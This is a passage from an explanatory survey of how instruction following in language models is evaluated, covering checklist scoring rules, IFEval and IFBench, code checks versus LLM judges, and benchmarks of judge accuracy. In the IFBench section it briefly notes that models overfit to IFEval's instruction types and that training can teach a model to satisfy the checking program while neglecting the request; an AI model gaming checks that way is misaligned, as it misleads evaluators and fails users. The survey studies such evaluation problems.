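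Checklists do make people agree more. Three experts assessed the responses of five models to 50 instructions, first with scores from 1 to 5 and then with checklists. For every pair of models, the researchers worked out which response each expert had rated higher, or whether the two responses had tied. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.28 with the scores and 0.53 with the checklists. Some of the gain may come from the experts having already read every response before they used the checklists. A checklist also fixes in advance what everyone looks for, so people who use the same list can agree closely and still all overlook something that isn't on it.

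### From answers to a score

Qin and colleagues combine the answers into the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), the number of requirements met divided by the number of all requirements. If *r<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 when a response meets requirement *j* of instruction *i* and 0 otherwise, and instruction *i* has *m<sub>i</sub>* requirements, then

DRFR = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *r<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m<sub>i</sub>*.

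Because this ratio pools all the questions, instructions with long checklists count for more. InFoBench's harder instructions make up half of the set but 69% of the questions. Claude 2.1 did better on the hard half than on the easy half and came third of six models. It would come fifth if the two halves had equal weight.

*CFBench* (2024), a set of 1,000 instructions, avoids this by first computing the share of requirements met for each instruction and then averaging over the *N* instructions:

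share met = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1/*m<sub>i</sub>*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *r<sub>ij</sub>*.

It also reports an all-or-nothing score, the share of instructions for which the response meets every requirement:

all-or-nothing = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*r*<sub>*i*1</sub> × *r*<sub>*i*2</sub> × … × *r*<sub>*im<sub>i</sub>*</sub>).

The share of requirements a model meets can be much higher than the share of instructions it follows in full. On the harder half of CFBench, OpenAI's o1-preview met 81% of the requirements but met every requirement in only 46% of the instructions.

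CFBench's third score is a compromise that separates primary from secondary requirements. A response that meets all the primary requirements gets 0.5 + 0.5*a*, where *a* is the share of secondary requirements met, and it passes if the result is above 0.8. To pass, then, it has to meet all the primary requirements and more than 60% of the secondary ones. CFBench bases the threshold on feedback from users about how much they tolerate. o1-preview scored 59% on the harder half.

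The choice of scoring rule can determine which of two models ranks higher. Suppose two models answer the same two instructions, each with one primary and four secondary requirements. Model A meets all five requirements of the first instruction but only two of the second. Model B meets four of the five on both instructions.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 70% | 80% |
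| All-or-nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Priority rule, if B misses a secondary requirement each time | 50% | 100% |
| Priority rule, if B misses the primary requirement each time | 50% | 0% |

All four rows of this table are based on correct answers to the checklist. A user who can easily fix one small fault would prefer B, but a program that rejects any response with a fault would work half the time with A and never with B.

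Such reversals also happen with real models. Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *TOWER*, gave the InFoBench questions different weights. They had GPT-4 Turbo arrange the questions for each instruction in a tree, with the most basic at the top. "Is the generated text a letter?", for instance, stands above the question of whether the letter is warm and supportive. A question on level *l* has the weight *w* = 1/*l*, and a weighted score for one response is

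Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>r<sub>j</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>*.

Among seven models, Llama 3 70B fell from second place with equal weights (82.7%) to fourth with the tree's weights (79.3%), while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from fifth (79.6%) to third (81.9%). Rankings by four students give the tree's weights some support. The tree's order of importance for the questions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the students' orders, almost as high as the students' agreement with each other (0.74). When GPT-4 Turbo instead scored each question's importance directly, the correlation was only 0.28.

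### Conditions, sequences and conversations

Averages treat requirements as independent, but some only apply if the response has met others. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) presents ComplexBench, which covers three ways of combining requirements. In an "and" instruction, they all apply at once, as in the hotel example. A "chain" sets several tasks in sequence, such as giving the year of a painting, then its background, then its impact. A "selection" makes the requirements depend on a condition, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. Instructions can also nest these structures. In samples from a large chat service, Wen and colleagues found selections and nesting mainly in requests from business and research users.

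People wrote a yes-or-no question for each requirement and each combination. The evaluation first extracts the part of the response that a question concerns, and then a language model answers the question, or a program does where the matter is one of counting or keywords. The score takes account of the structure. As *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes the rule, failing a prerequisite means failing every requirement that depends on it. In symbols, the adjusted answer is

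*r*′<sub>*j*</sub> = *r<sub>j</sub>* × Π<sub>*k*</sub> *r*′<sub>*k*</sub>,

where *k* runs over the prerequisites of *j*.

Suppose a model has to classify a customer's comment and, if it is negative, analyse the reasons and suggest a remedy. A model that mistakes an angry comment for praise may write a thank-you note that is short, friendly and free of errors. A plain average would reward the note for those qualities. The dependency rule gives it no points for any requirement that depends on the classification, which is closer to the note's value to the company. However, if the judge wrongly answers "no" to the question about the classification, the response also loses the points for every requirement that depends on it, so a reviewer should check the prerequisites first.

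A model can also get a selection right by luck, since it will sometimes pick the right branch even if it ignores the condition. Wen and colleagues found that their annotators put the correct branch in some positions more often than in others, so the team wrote extra versions of these instructions with changed conditions until each position was correct equally often.

In a conversation, a requirement from the first message may still apply in the fifth, or the user may have moved on to another task. *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes both situations in its 1,329 test cases, which are modelled on office work in 12 languages. A response passes only if it meets every requirement, and a conversation passes only if every response in it passes. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each turn would therefore pass a three-turn conversation about half the time. None of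 the 31 models tested passed more than 70% of the whole set.

Many products add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user doesn't see. Its requirements belong on the checklist for every turn, and they may conflict with what the user wants. Ziems and colleagues mention system-level instructions as a case for weighting checklist items unequally.

### Who writes the checklist, and what can go wrong?

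For InFoBench, a specialist in the subject wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second specialist reviewed them until the two agreed. This is too slow for a service that receives new instructions all day. TICK, a method from 2024, instead has a language model write two to eight questions for each instruction. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compares TICK's prompt with five others, using GPT-4o to write all the checklists. One variant halves the usual number of questions, another has GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its first list, and a third tells it to consider possible answers, which produces questions such as whether the response correctly simplifies a derivative to 4*x* + 5. Such questions are easier for the judge to answer, but if GPT-4o gets the derivative wrong, every correct response will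 fail the checklist.

Generated checklists omit some questions that experts include. Furuhashi and colleagues compared 116 of the InFoBench experts' questions with 158 generated ones by hand. About 42% of the experts' questions had no generated counterpart, and these mostly concerned the format of the output. About a third of the generated questions had no counterpart among the experts', but many of these raised points that mattered for judging the response even though the instruction did not state them.

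Questions can also overlap. A response to the hotel instruction with ten perfect reviews and no summary fails questions 6, 7 and 8, and scores 5 out of 8, or 63%. If a single question covered the summary, the same response would score 5 out of 6, or 83%. The way an instruction is divided therefore affects how much each requirement counts, even when the formula counts all questions equally. Splitting too little can hide which requirement failed. Question 4, for example, covers the positive and the negative reviews together, so a "no" doesn't show which group has the wrong number.

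It is harder to decide whether to include requirements that the user has not stated. *XIFBench* (2025) has GPT-4o write its checklists and tells it to take every requirement strictly from the instruction, without inference. A reviewer can then trace each question to the user's words. But someone who asks for a translation in a certain format presumably also wants the translation to be correct, and a list of the stated requirements may not include that. Park and colleagues therefore add implicit requirements, such as the tone or language of the answer. These are easier to dispute because they are based on guesses about what the user meant.

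People also discover what they want by looking at responses. Park and colleagues' annotators first wrote requirements from the instructions alone, then studied various models' responses and added requirements that had not been evident before. The revised lists probably describe a satisfactory answer better. But scores from the two versions aren't comparable because they measure different requirements, so the record of a verdict needs to show which version the judge used. If the annotators have mostly seen one model's outputs, revision can also bias comparisons against that model, because they will mostly add requirements that it breaks.

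Language models can help find faulty checklists, though not reliably. Park and colleagues used one to look for errors and for unnecessary or missing requirements, and then had people revise the lists. In a later test, OpenAI's o3 tried to identify which lists people had changed. Its F1 score was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is best and both false alarms and misses lower the score. The score fell to 0.33 when o3 was not told to look for missing requirements, so omissions seem to have been the main fault in lists that people had written with some care.

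### Do finer criteria bring verdicts closer to people's?

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested how much detail a judge needs when it scores aspects. They took eight datasets with human scores on 34 aspects and gave the judges three prompts. The first was only an instruction to rate the quality of the response from 1 to 5. The second named the aspect, for example the "logicality" of a story. The third added a full rubric, in which a story gets a 2 if one or two things in it make sense and a 4 if all but one or two do. The table shows the average correlation with the human scores.

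| Judge | Quality only | Aspect named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The researchers conclude that more detailed instructions improve the correlation by 4% at most, but their results vary more than that suggests. Averaged over these six judges, naming the aspect added 0.04 and the rubric another 0.02. Llama 3 8B gained almost 0.10 in total, while Phi-3 did worse with the rubric than without it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge, adding the rubric to the aspect's name made practically no difference.

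Rubrics helped more where the aspect was unusual. On one set of stories, with aspects such as logicality, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.27 with the aspect's name and to 0.34 with the rubric. On news summaries, where the aspects included fluency, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.38. A capable model has presumably learned what people mean by fluent writing, but without a rubric it has no way to determine what a particular group of researchers meant by a logicality of 3.

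Murugadoss and colleagues' finding that describing the scale more precisely adds little can be reconciled with FLASK. When Ye and colleagues removed the rubric from the FLASK prompt, GPT-4's correlation with people fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. When they removed the reference answer, it fell to 0.57. Kim and colleagues also found that the reference answer mattered more than the rubric when they trained a smaller Prometheus without one or the other. Murugadoss and colleagues gave their judges no reference answers, so their study doesn't show that judges gain little from other kinds of help.

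Furuhashi and colleagues tested checklists on eight judges, from models with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. When choosing the better of two responses, mostly from LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. GPT-4o was one of the exceptions and did worst with the checklist it had criticised and rewritten. No single way of writing the checklists was best for every judge. The researchers also tried using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed, which made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type.

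For scores from 1 to 5 on InFoBench responses, it made none in any of the 48. The human scores are a weak standard there, since the experts' scores correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easy instructions and 0.52 on the hard ones. Furuhashi and colleagues picked out questions whose removal brought the judge closer to the human scores, inspected a sample by hand, and found more than 85% of it reasonable. They take this to mean that human scoring is inconsistent. It could also mean that people give some requirements much more weight than others when they choose a single score.

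Park and colleagues compared both kinds of design directly, on 150 responses that three people had passed or failed without a list of criteria. Agreement between the judge and the majority of the three, measured by kappa, was 0.31 with FLASK's skills, 0.40 with an MT-Bench-style overall score and 0.47 with their checklists. When the judge used the same checklists only as guidance for a score from 1 to 5, kappa was 0.43. With so few responses, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Being able to dispute a checklist's answers one at a time is therefore a stronger reason to use one than any gain in accuracy.

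## Which requirements can be checked by code?

Some questions on a checklist don't need a language model to answer them. In the hotel example, a program can count the reviews and confirm that each begins with "CUSTOMER" and a number. A program that decides whether a response meets a requirement is a code check. For the instruction to avoid the letter "e", two lines of Python are enough:

```python
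def no_letter_e(response):
    return "e" not in response.lower()
```

The second line converts the response to lower case, so that a capital "E" also counts, and returns True if it finds no "e". It returns False for the pond-and-fox response. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. A reviewer who can read code can learn the whole criterion from the two lines, which is rarely possible with an LLM judge's verdict.

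### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark that a team at Google built entirely from requirements that code can check, which they call "verifiable instructions". It covers 25 types of instruction that the researchers considered easy to verify or common in practice. Some set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, or how often a keyword or letter should appear. Others require a particular language, capital letters only, a title in double angular brackets, a postscript or a response without commas.

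Adding such requirements to a request at random can produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. The researchers therefore built the prompts in four steps:

1. They added one to three randomly chosen requirements to a simple request.
2. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, and removed these.
3. They used a model again to rephrase the prompts, so that a high score would not just reflect familiarity with one wording.
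4. They checked and edited every prompt by hand.

The result was 541 prompts, of which *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts 305 with one requirement, 179 with two and 57 with three. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program counts the words but doesn't check the answer, so a response within the limit would pass even if it named the wrong person.

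Even simple requirements have edge cases. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold. Most readers would accept this, but the asterisks that mark bold type break an exact match. IFEval's strict score counts the email as a failure. For the loose score, the program also tests altered copies of the response: one without the asterisks, one without the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), one without the last line, and every combination of these changes. With the original, that makes eight versions *T*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) to *T*<sub>8</sub>(*r*) of a response *r*, and one success is enough:

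loose(*r*) = max{strict(*T*<sub>1</sub>(*r*)), …, strict(*T*<sub>8</sub>(*r*))}.

Loose scoring can also accept responses that break the rule. If the pond-and-fox response has its two sentences on separate lines, removing the last line leaves "Sunlight glows on a still pond", which contains no "e", so the response passes. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. The two scores differed little in their tests. In November 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the requirements by the strict score and 85.4% by the loose one. It met every requirement in 76.9% and 79.3% of the prompts, respectively.

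Rejecting a good response, as in the cake example, is also the more common error in programs that mark answers to mathematics problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The most common reason for rejecting these was that their language, formatting or notation differed from the reference answer.

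### IFBench and the current scores

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models had learned to follow precise instructions in general. IFBench has 58 new types of requirement. One is that no two consecutive words share a first letter, and another is that each sentence be a fixed number of words longer than the last. The researchers added these requirements to 300 previously unreleased requests, mostly from real users, and people checked that each requirement was compatible with its request.

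Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The open model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types, learning those types rather than the general skill.

The gap alone doesn't prove this, because many of the new requirements are also harder. More direct support comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained a model on IFEval's requirement types but filled in different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. The model did consistently worse on IFEval than models whose training had included the test's range. In another experiment, they trained a version of Tülu on IFEval's types and 29 others, none of them in IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, so training on some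 types does improve performance on others. However, such training can also teach a model to satisfy the checking program while neglecting the request.

IFEval scores are now so high that the benchmark barely separates the best models. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats ranked Qwen3.5-27B first at 95.0%, and the average over 64 models was 84.4%. IFBench scores have also risen a great deal. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each.

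IFBench rankings differ from rankings of general ability. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, reported in May that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. An analyst at the firm said that instruction following is a narrow skill that rarely improves as a by-product of training on coding or tool use. The rankings may also differ because some of IFBench's requirements, such as writing ten palindromes, are ones few users ask for. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some requirements seem contrived because the benchmark is limited to what code can check.

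### Dividing the work between code and a judge

Most real instructions mix countable requirements with others, so many evaluations use a program to check the countable ones and an LLM judge to check the rest. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) applies this to long documents. The model under test receives an outline, and most tasks attach each requirement to one section. In one task, the section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. A program can count the word, while the judge decides whether the section covers the origins. The program reads only that section, so uses of "tournament" elsewhere don't count.

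The judge's verdicts are less reliable than the program's. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 score of only 0.73 against human annotations. The benchmark combines both sets of verdicts into one weighted score, so a reviewer with limited time should probably check the judge's verdicts first.

*AGENTIF* (2025) also has a middle category, in which a language model extracts a passage and a program checks it, much as in ComplexBench. If an instruction limits the closing summary to 50 words, for example, the model finds the summary and the program counts its words. The count will be exact, but if the model has picked the wrong paragraph, the program will count the wrong text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) automates more of the process. A language model writes either a program or a yes-or-no question for each requirement, taking into account which requirements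 depend on others.

*VerIF* (2025) tested whether the division improves verdicts on which of two responses better follows an instruction. Using code for some requirements and a language model for the others worked much better than using either for everything. Code was more accurate on requirements such as keywords and length, while the language model was more accurate on less clear-cut ones. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) recommends the same division for auditing business software, partly because judges tend to give a different number each time they are asked for a word count.

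People can't write a new program for every instruction. *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ARJudge, a judge trained to write its own. ARJudge is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 25,000 examples. Given an instruction and two responses, it first writes a few evaluation questions. It answers some in prose and others by writing a Python function and running it on the responses. A copy of the same model without the fine-tuning then reads all the results and chooses the better response.

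Xu and colleagues report that ARJudge's code-based analyses raised its accuracy in evaluating instruction following by up to 11.1% over text analyses alone. But their test of this ability used the output of IFEval's own programs as the standard, not human labels, and the training examples included requirements modelled on IFEval's types. The test shows that ARJudge can reproduce checks much like those it was trained on, but not how often the checks match what users mean. All of its functions ran without errors, but they could still have tested the wrong thing.

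### Code and a judge on the same computer tasks

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, here language models that operate desktop software such as spreadsheets and browsers. Code checks inspect the software's files, databases and settings to determine what the agent changed. For 120 tasks, people and an LLM judge also assessed the same completed work, which allows both methods to be compared with human verdicts. The judge used the same checklists as the code. It read the log of the agent's actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence and examined the screenshots from those steps, and it could request more screenshots.

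| Agreement with people | Code | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task passes only if every item passes, so one misjudged item can reverse the verdict. The full benchmark has about seven items per task.

Many of the judge's errors seem to come from seeing screenshots rather than files. If an agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot looks almost right, but the file clearly shows the mistake. Because the program also had better evidence, the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between a program and a language model. A judge that could read the same files might do better.

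The programs, which language models had written, also needed a lot of repair. Wei and colleagues ran them on 450 simple trial tasks and compared their verdicts with an LLM evaluator's. The programs and the evaluator disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of these. An automatic procedure fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks that people had assessed, these fixes raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. More than half of the code's lead over the judge on whole tasks therefore came from debugging.

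Wei and colleagues also excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because each had at least one requirement that code can't check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect them.

### When the program checks a proxy

A program tests exactly what its code specifies, which may differ from what the user meant. Suppose a response to the letter-e instruction begins "A café glows by a pond." The function above returns True because computers treat "é" and "e" as different characters, but most people would probably count the accented letter as an "e" in a word puzzle. The Cyrillic letter "е" also passes, although it looks identical, and so does an empty response. A programmer can fix each of these cases but has to think of it first.

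Other requirements have no exact test, so the program has to check a proxy, a feature that usually accompanies the required quality. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents obey a software project's rules, distinguishes exact tests from proxies in its guidelines for the people who review its checks. Counting the characters in the summary of a change is an exact test of a rule about length. Looking for words that end in "-ed" is only a proxy for a rule about the past tense, since it misses "wrote" and accepts "need". IFBench has similar cases, such as the requirement that a response start with a verb, since "water" is a verb in "Water the plants" but a noun in "Water boils".

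A code check that relies on a proxy can produce a precise but doubtful figure. In one of ARJudge's examples, a user wants a cover letter that refers to each bullet point in a job description. ARJudge's program reports that one letter includes 50% of the points and the other none. The program presumably searches for words from the bullet points, so it would miss duties that a letter describes in different words. A reviewer who sees only the percentages has no reason to suspect this, so the record of a code check should include the code.

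### Conditional instructions

Another problem is that a response alone may not show whether it followed an instruction of the form "if X, do Y". When Y is missing, the response may have broken the rule, or X may have been false, in which case leaving Y out was correct. Shergadwala calls this "counterfactual blindness" and excluded all conditional instructions from a study of judges for human-resources software. Suppose an application has to mention a bonus in an employee's review if the employee is eligible, and a review mentions none. Neither a program nor a judge can tell from the review alone whether this is a mistake, but either could with the employee's eligibility record.

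Where that evidence is available, the rule can become two checks. *AGENTIF* uses a language model to split a conditional requirement into a yes-or-no question about the condition and a requirement that applies if the answer is yes. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions* does the same in code, with a precondition that selects the cases the rule covers and a postcondition that tests them.

When a requirement applies only under a certain condition, the condition is often harder to check than the requirement. Suppose a response must have a title in double angular brackets if it mentions an animal. Finding the brackets is easy, but a precondition that searches for a list of animal names may include "fox" and lack "vixen". The program would then treat the rule as inapplicable to an untitled story about a vixen and leave the violation out of the score. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions* warns reviewers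 in its guidelines about this error, and about preconditions so broad that they mark unrelated work as a violation. A reviewer can catch the missing title only if the record also lists the rules that the program marked as inapplicable.

### Who decides what code can settle?

A benchmark's designers can sort its requirements once, by hand, by whether code can check them. A system that keeps receiving new rules would have to sort them automatically, and *AGENTIF* already uses a language model for this. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tests whether models can do it reliably.

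Rhodes collected 832 single conditions from six sources. IFEval supplied conditions that code can clearly check, and MT-Bench supplied ones that clearly need judgment. The harder conditions came from the EU AI Act, from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US securities firms, and from the rules of an AI agent that handles credit. The sixth source was a synthetic set with known labels. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B labelled each condition "decidable" if a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts without interpretation, and "judgment" otherwise. For example, a rule that a firm must keep its logs for 24 months is decidable, while a rule that a disclosure must be adequate needs judgment. Across several versions of the prompt and the conditions, the models produced about 22,000 labels.

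Pairs of models agreed closely on the clear cases (kappa of 0.92 to 0.99), but much less on the 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA (0.20 to 0.50). GPT-4o classified 41 of those conditions as decidable, while Llama classified 145. The same model can be cautious on one set of rules and not on another, so choosing the most cautious model doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o wrongly classified only 1% of the judgment conditions in the regulations as decidable, but 71% of those in the credit agent's rules. This is the more dangerous error, because the system then enforces a poor check and never passes the question to a judge. Mistaking a decidable condition for a judgment condition only adds an unnecessary call to a judge.

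More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often, but not reliably on the right answer. They agreed on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disagreed on, and their shared label was correct for 57.7% of these. Labelling all 71 as "decidable" would have been correct for 74.6%.

Rhodes also tried accepting a condition only when all four models called it decidable. On the regulations, 97.0% of the accepted conditions were decidable, but the method found only a fifth of the decidable ones. On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake, 82.9% of the accepted conditions were decidable. Rhodes therefore proposes a further test called COVER, in which a model writes the check and the system tries it out. The check must rely on data that the agent can't alter, and its result must change when relevant data change but not when only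 the wording does. On the agent's rules, COVER raised the share of accepted conditions that were decidable only to 85.0%, and it replaced 27.4% of the calls to a judge, compared with 56.2% for unanimity alone.

The exact error rates are uncertain because a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulations, and the credit agent's rules include only 24 judgment conditions. The disagreement between models is better established because measuring it needs no reference labels. The four models are now old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, wrongly calling 41% of the judgment conditions in the regulations decidable and 92% of those in the agent's rules.

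*TellOnce* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on a smaller and narrower task. Its system turns users' corrections of coding agents into automatic checks, and can decline to write one. Of 31 rules, 19 could not be judged reliably from the event the system could observe, and it declined all 19. Of the 12 checkable rules, only eight got a check that passed every test case.

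## How accurate are verdicts on single requirements?

A checklist replaces one large decision with several small ones. Programs can make some of these, and an LLM judge has to make the rest, such as whether a summary captures the key points of ten hotel reviews. Most tests of judges compare verdicts on whole responses with human preferences, which gives little evidence of how accurate these small decisions are. Three benchmarks from 2026, RubricEval, MCJudgeBench and RuVerBench, instead compare the verdict on each requirement with a gold label.

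### RubricEval

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 20,685 requirements that people had written or checked for earlier benchmarks, including InFoBench, ComplexBench and CFBench. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters answered the instructions, so the failures are ones that models really produce. Labelling everything by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used LLM judges to find the interesting cases and label them:

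1. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each judged a response's whole checklist in one pass. The researchers discarded every requirement on which all four agreed.
2. The same four models judged each disputed requirement again, this time on its own and with a rationale. If all four now agreed, their verdict became the gold label and the case joined the easy set, which has 2,034 items.
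3. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four rationales and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the case joined the hard set, which has 1,452 items. The researchers dropped the others.

The benchmark has 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a response, one requirement and a label of "met" or "not met". Four judges gave verdicts on both halves. The table shows their balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

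| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set. Among the models tested only on the hard set, o3 scored 84.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%.

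Even the easy set contains only requirements on which four capable judges at first disagreed, and the hard set contains those on which they disagreed twice, so these figures are not error rates for everyday judging. The selection also puts the four models that did the sorting at a disadvantage, because they disagreed on a yes-or-no question for every item in the hard set, and so for every item at least one of them was wrong. That may partly explain the low scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 (63.1%).

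The top of the ranking is also uncertain, because o3 helped to set the labels on the hard set and then came first on it. Two people labelled a random sample of 160 items from both sets and agreed with the benchmark's labels on 85.0% of them, so a judge that always agreed with these people would score only about 85%, much the same as o3. The comparison between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b is more informative, because neither helped to set the labels and they are 20 points apart on the same hard items.

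Pan and colleagues also sorted the requirements by type. GPT-4o did worst on requirements about order, such as sorting a list by publication date. Its accuracy over both sets was 61% on these, compared with 79% on tone. But gpt-oss-120b did better on order (95%) than on tone (87%). A program could check many requirements about order, so a user might not need a judge for them. All four judges had trouble with requirements to stay in a persona, which leave more room for interpretation.

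### One call per requirement or one pass over the checklist?

A judge can answer the whole checklist in one output or receive each requirement in a separate call. Separate calls take longer and cost more because the judge rereads the instruction and the response each time. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample from both sets, asking for a rationale before each verdict. The figures are again balanced accuracy.

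| Judge | Items | Separate calls | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | all | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| | easy | 95.7% | 79.8% |
| | hard | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | all | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| | easy | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| | hard | 62.8% | 57.6% |

Without rationales, all four of the overall figures were seven to nine points lower, and separate calls still did better.

However, the benchmark's design favours separate calls. It includes only items on which one-pass verdicts had conflicted, so one-pass judging was bound to look unreliable. The easy set's labels come from verdicts that GPT-4.1 and three other models gave in separate calls, so GPT-4.1's score of 95.7% there mostly reflects agreement with its own verdicts. On the hard set, where its verdicts didn't set the labels, separate calls raised its score by only four points. Qwen2.5-32B, which wasn't one of the labelling models, gained five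 points on the hard set and eleven on the easy one, so the advantage of separate calls is probably real but smaller than the overall figures suggest.

Separate calls with rationales also brought different judges' scores closer together. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 scored the same responses, which Qwen2.5-7B had written for CFBench. In one pass without rationales, GPT-5.1 gave them 55% and GPT-4o gave them 80%, a 25-point difference that came from the judges rather than the responses. With separate calls and rationales, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, a 12-point difference.

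When judges differ less, a benchmark score depends less on which judge is used, but judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), having a model clarify the wording of the criteria made judges agree more with each other but did not make them agree more with people.

Studies with human labels give mixed results on whether judging all criteria in one pass is more accurate than judging each in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. One pass was slightly more accurate for all three, by 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3 points respectively. For Luna and Gemini, the gain came from a single set of essays by language learners. Most of the criteria asked for a level on a graded scale, but the two sets with only yes-or-no criteria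 also showed little difference between the methods. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

The methods are equally accurate but don't always give the same verdicts. Switching from separate calls to one pass changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Some of this is random variation, since repeating the one-pass run on a sample of the texts changed between 7% and 14% of verdicts. These changes largely cancel out in an average score, but a person who contests a single verdict might have received a different one from the other method.

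The judge's strength seems to matter. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging all criteria in one pass lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, answer "true" more often, especially for criteria in the first and middle parts of the list, while the larger gpt-oss-20b changed much less. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that fine-grained judging of research agents detected more failures than holistic judging, by over 30 points in several settings.

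### When most requirements are met

MCJudgeBench, by Lee and colleagues, includes requirements whether or not they are disputed, and people assigned all its labels. The judge answers "yes", "partial" or "no" for every requirement in one pass. A program that always prints "yes" would score 555/653, or 85.0%. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, or about five more correct verdicts. Some models were run both with and without reasoning, making 11 runs in total, and only three of these scored higher than the program.

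A judge that finds real failures can still score lower than this program if it also raises false alarms, so Lee and colleagues report macro-F1 as well. For each label, let TP be the number of times the judge gives the label correctly, FP the number of times it gives the label wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given the label but didn't. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

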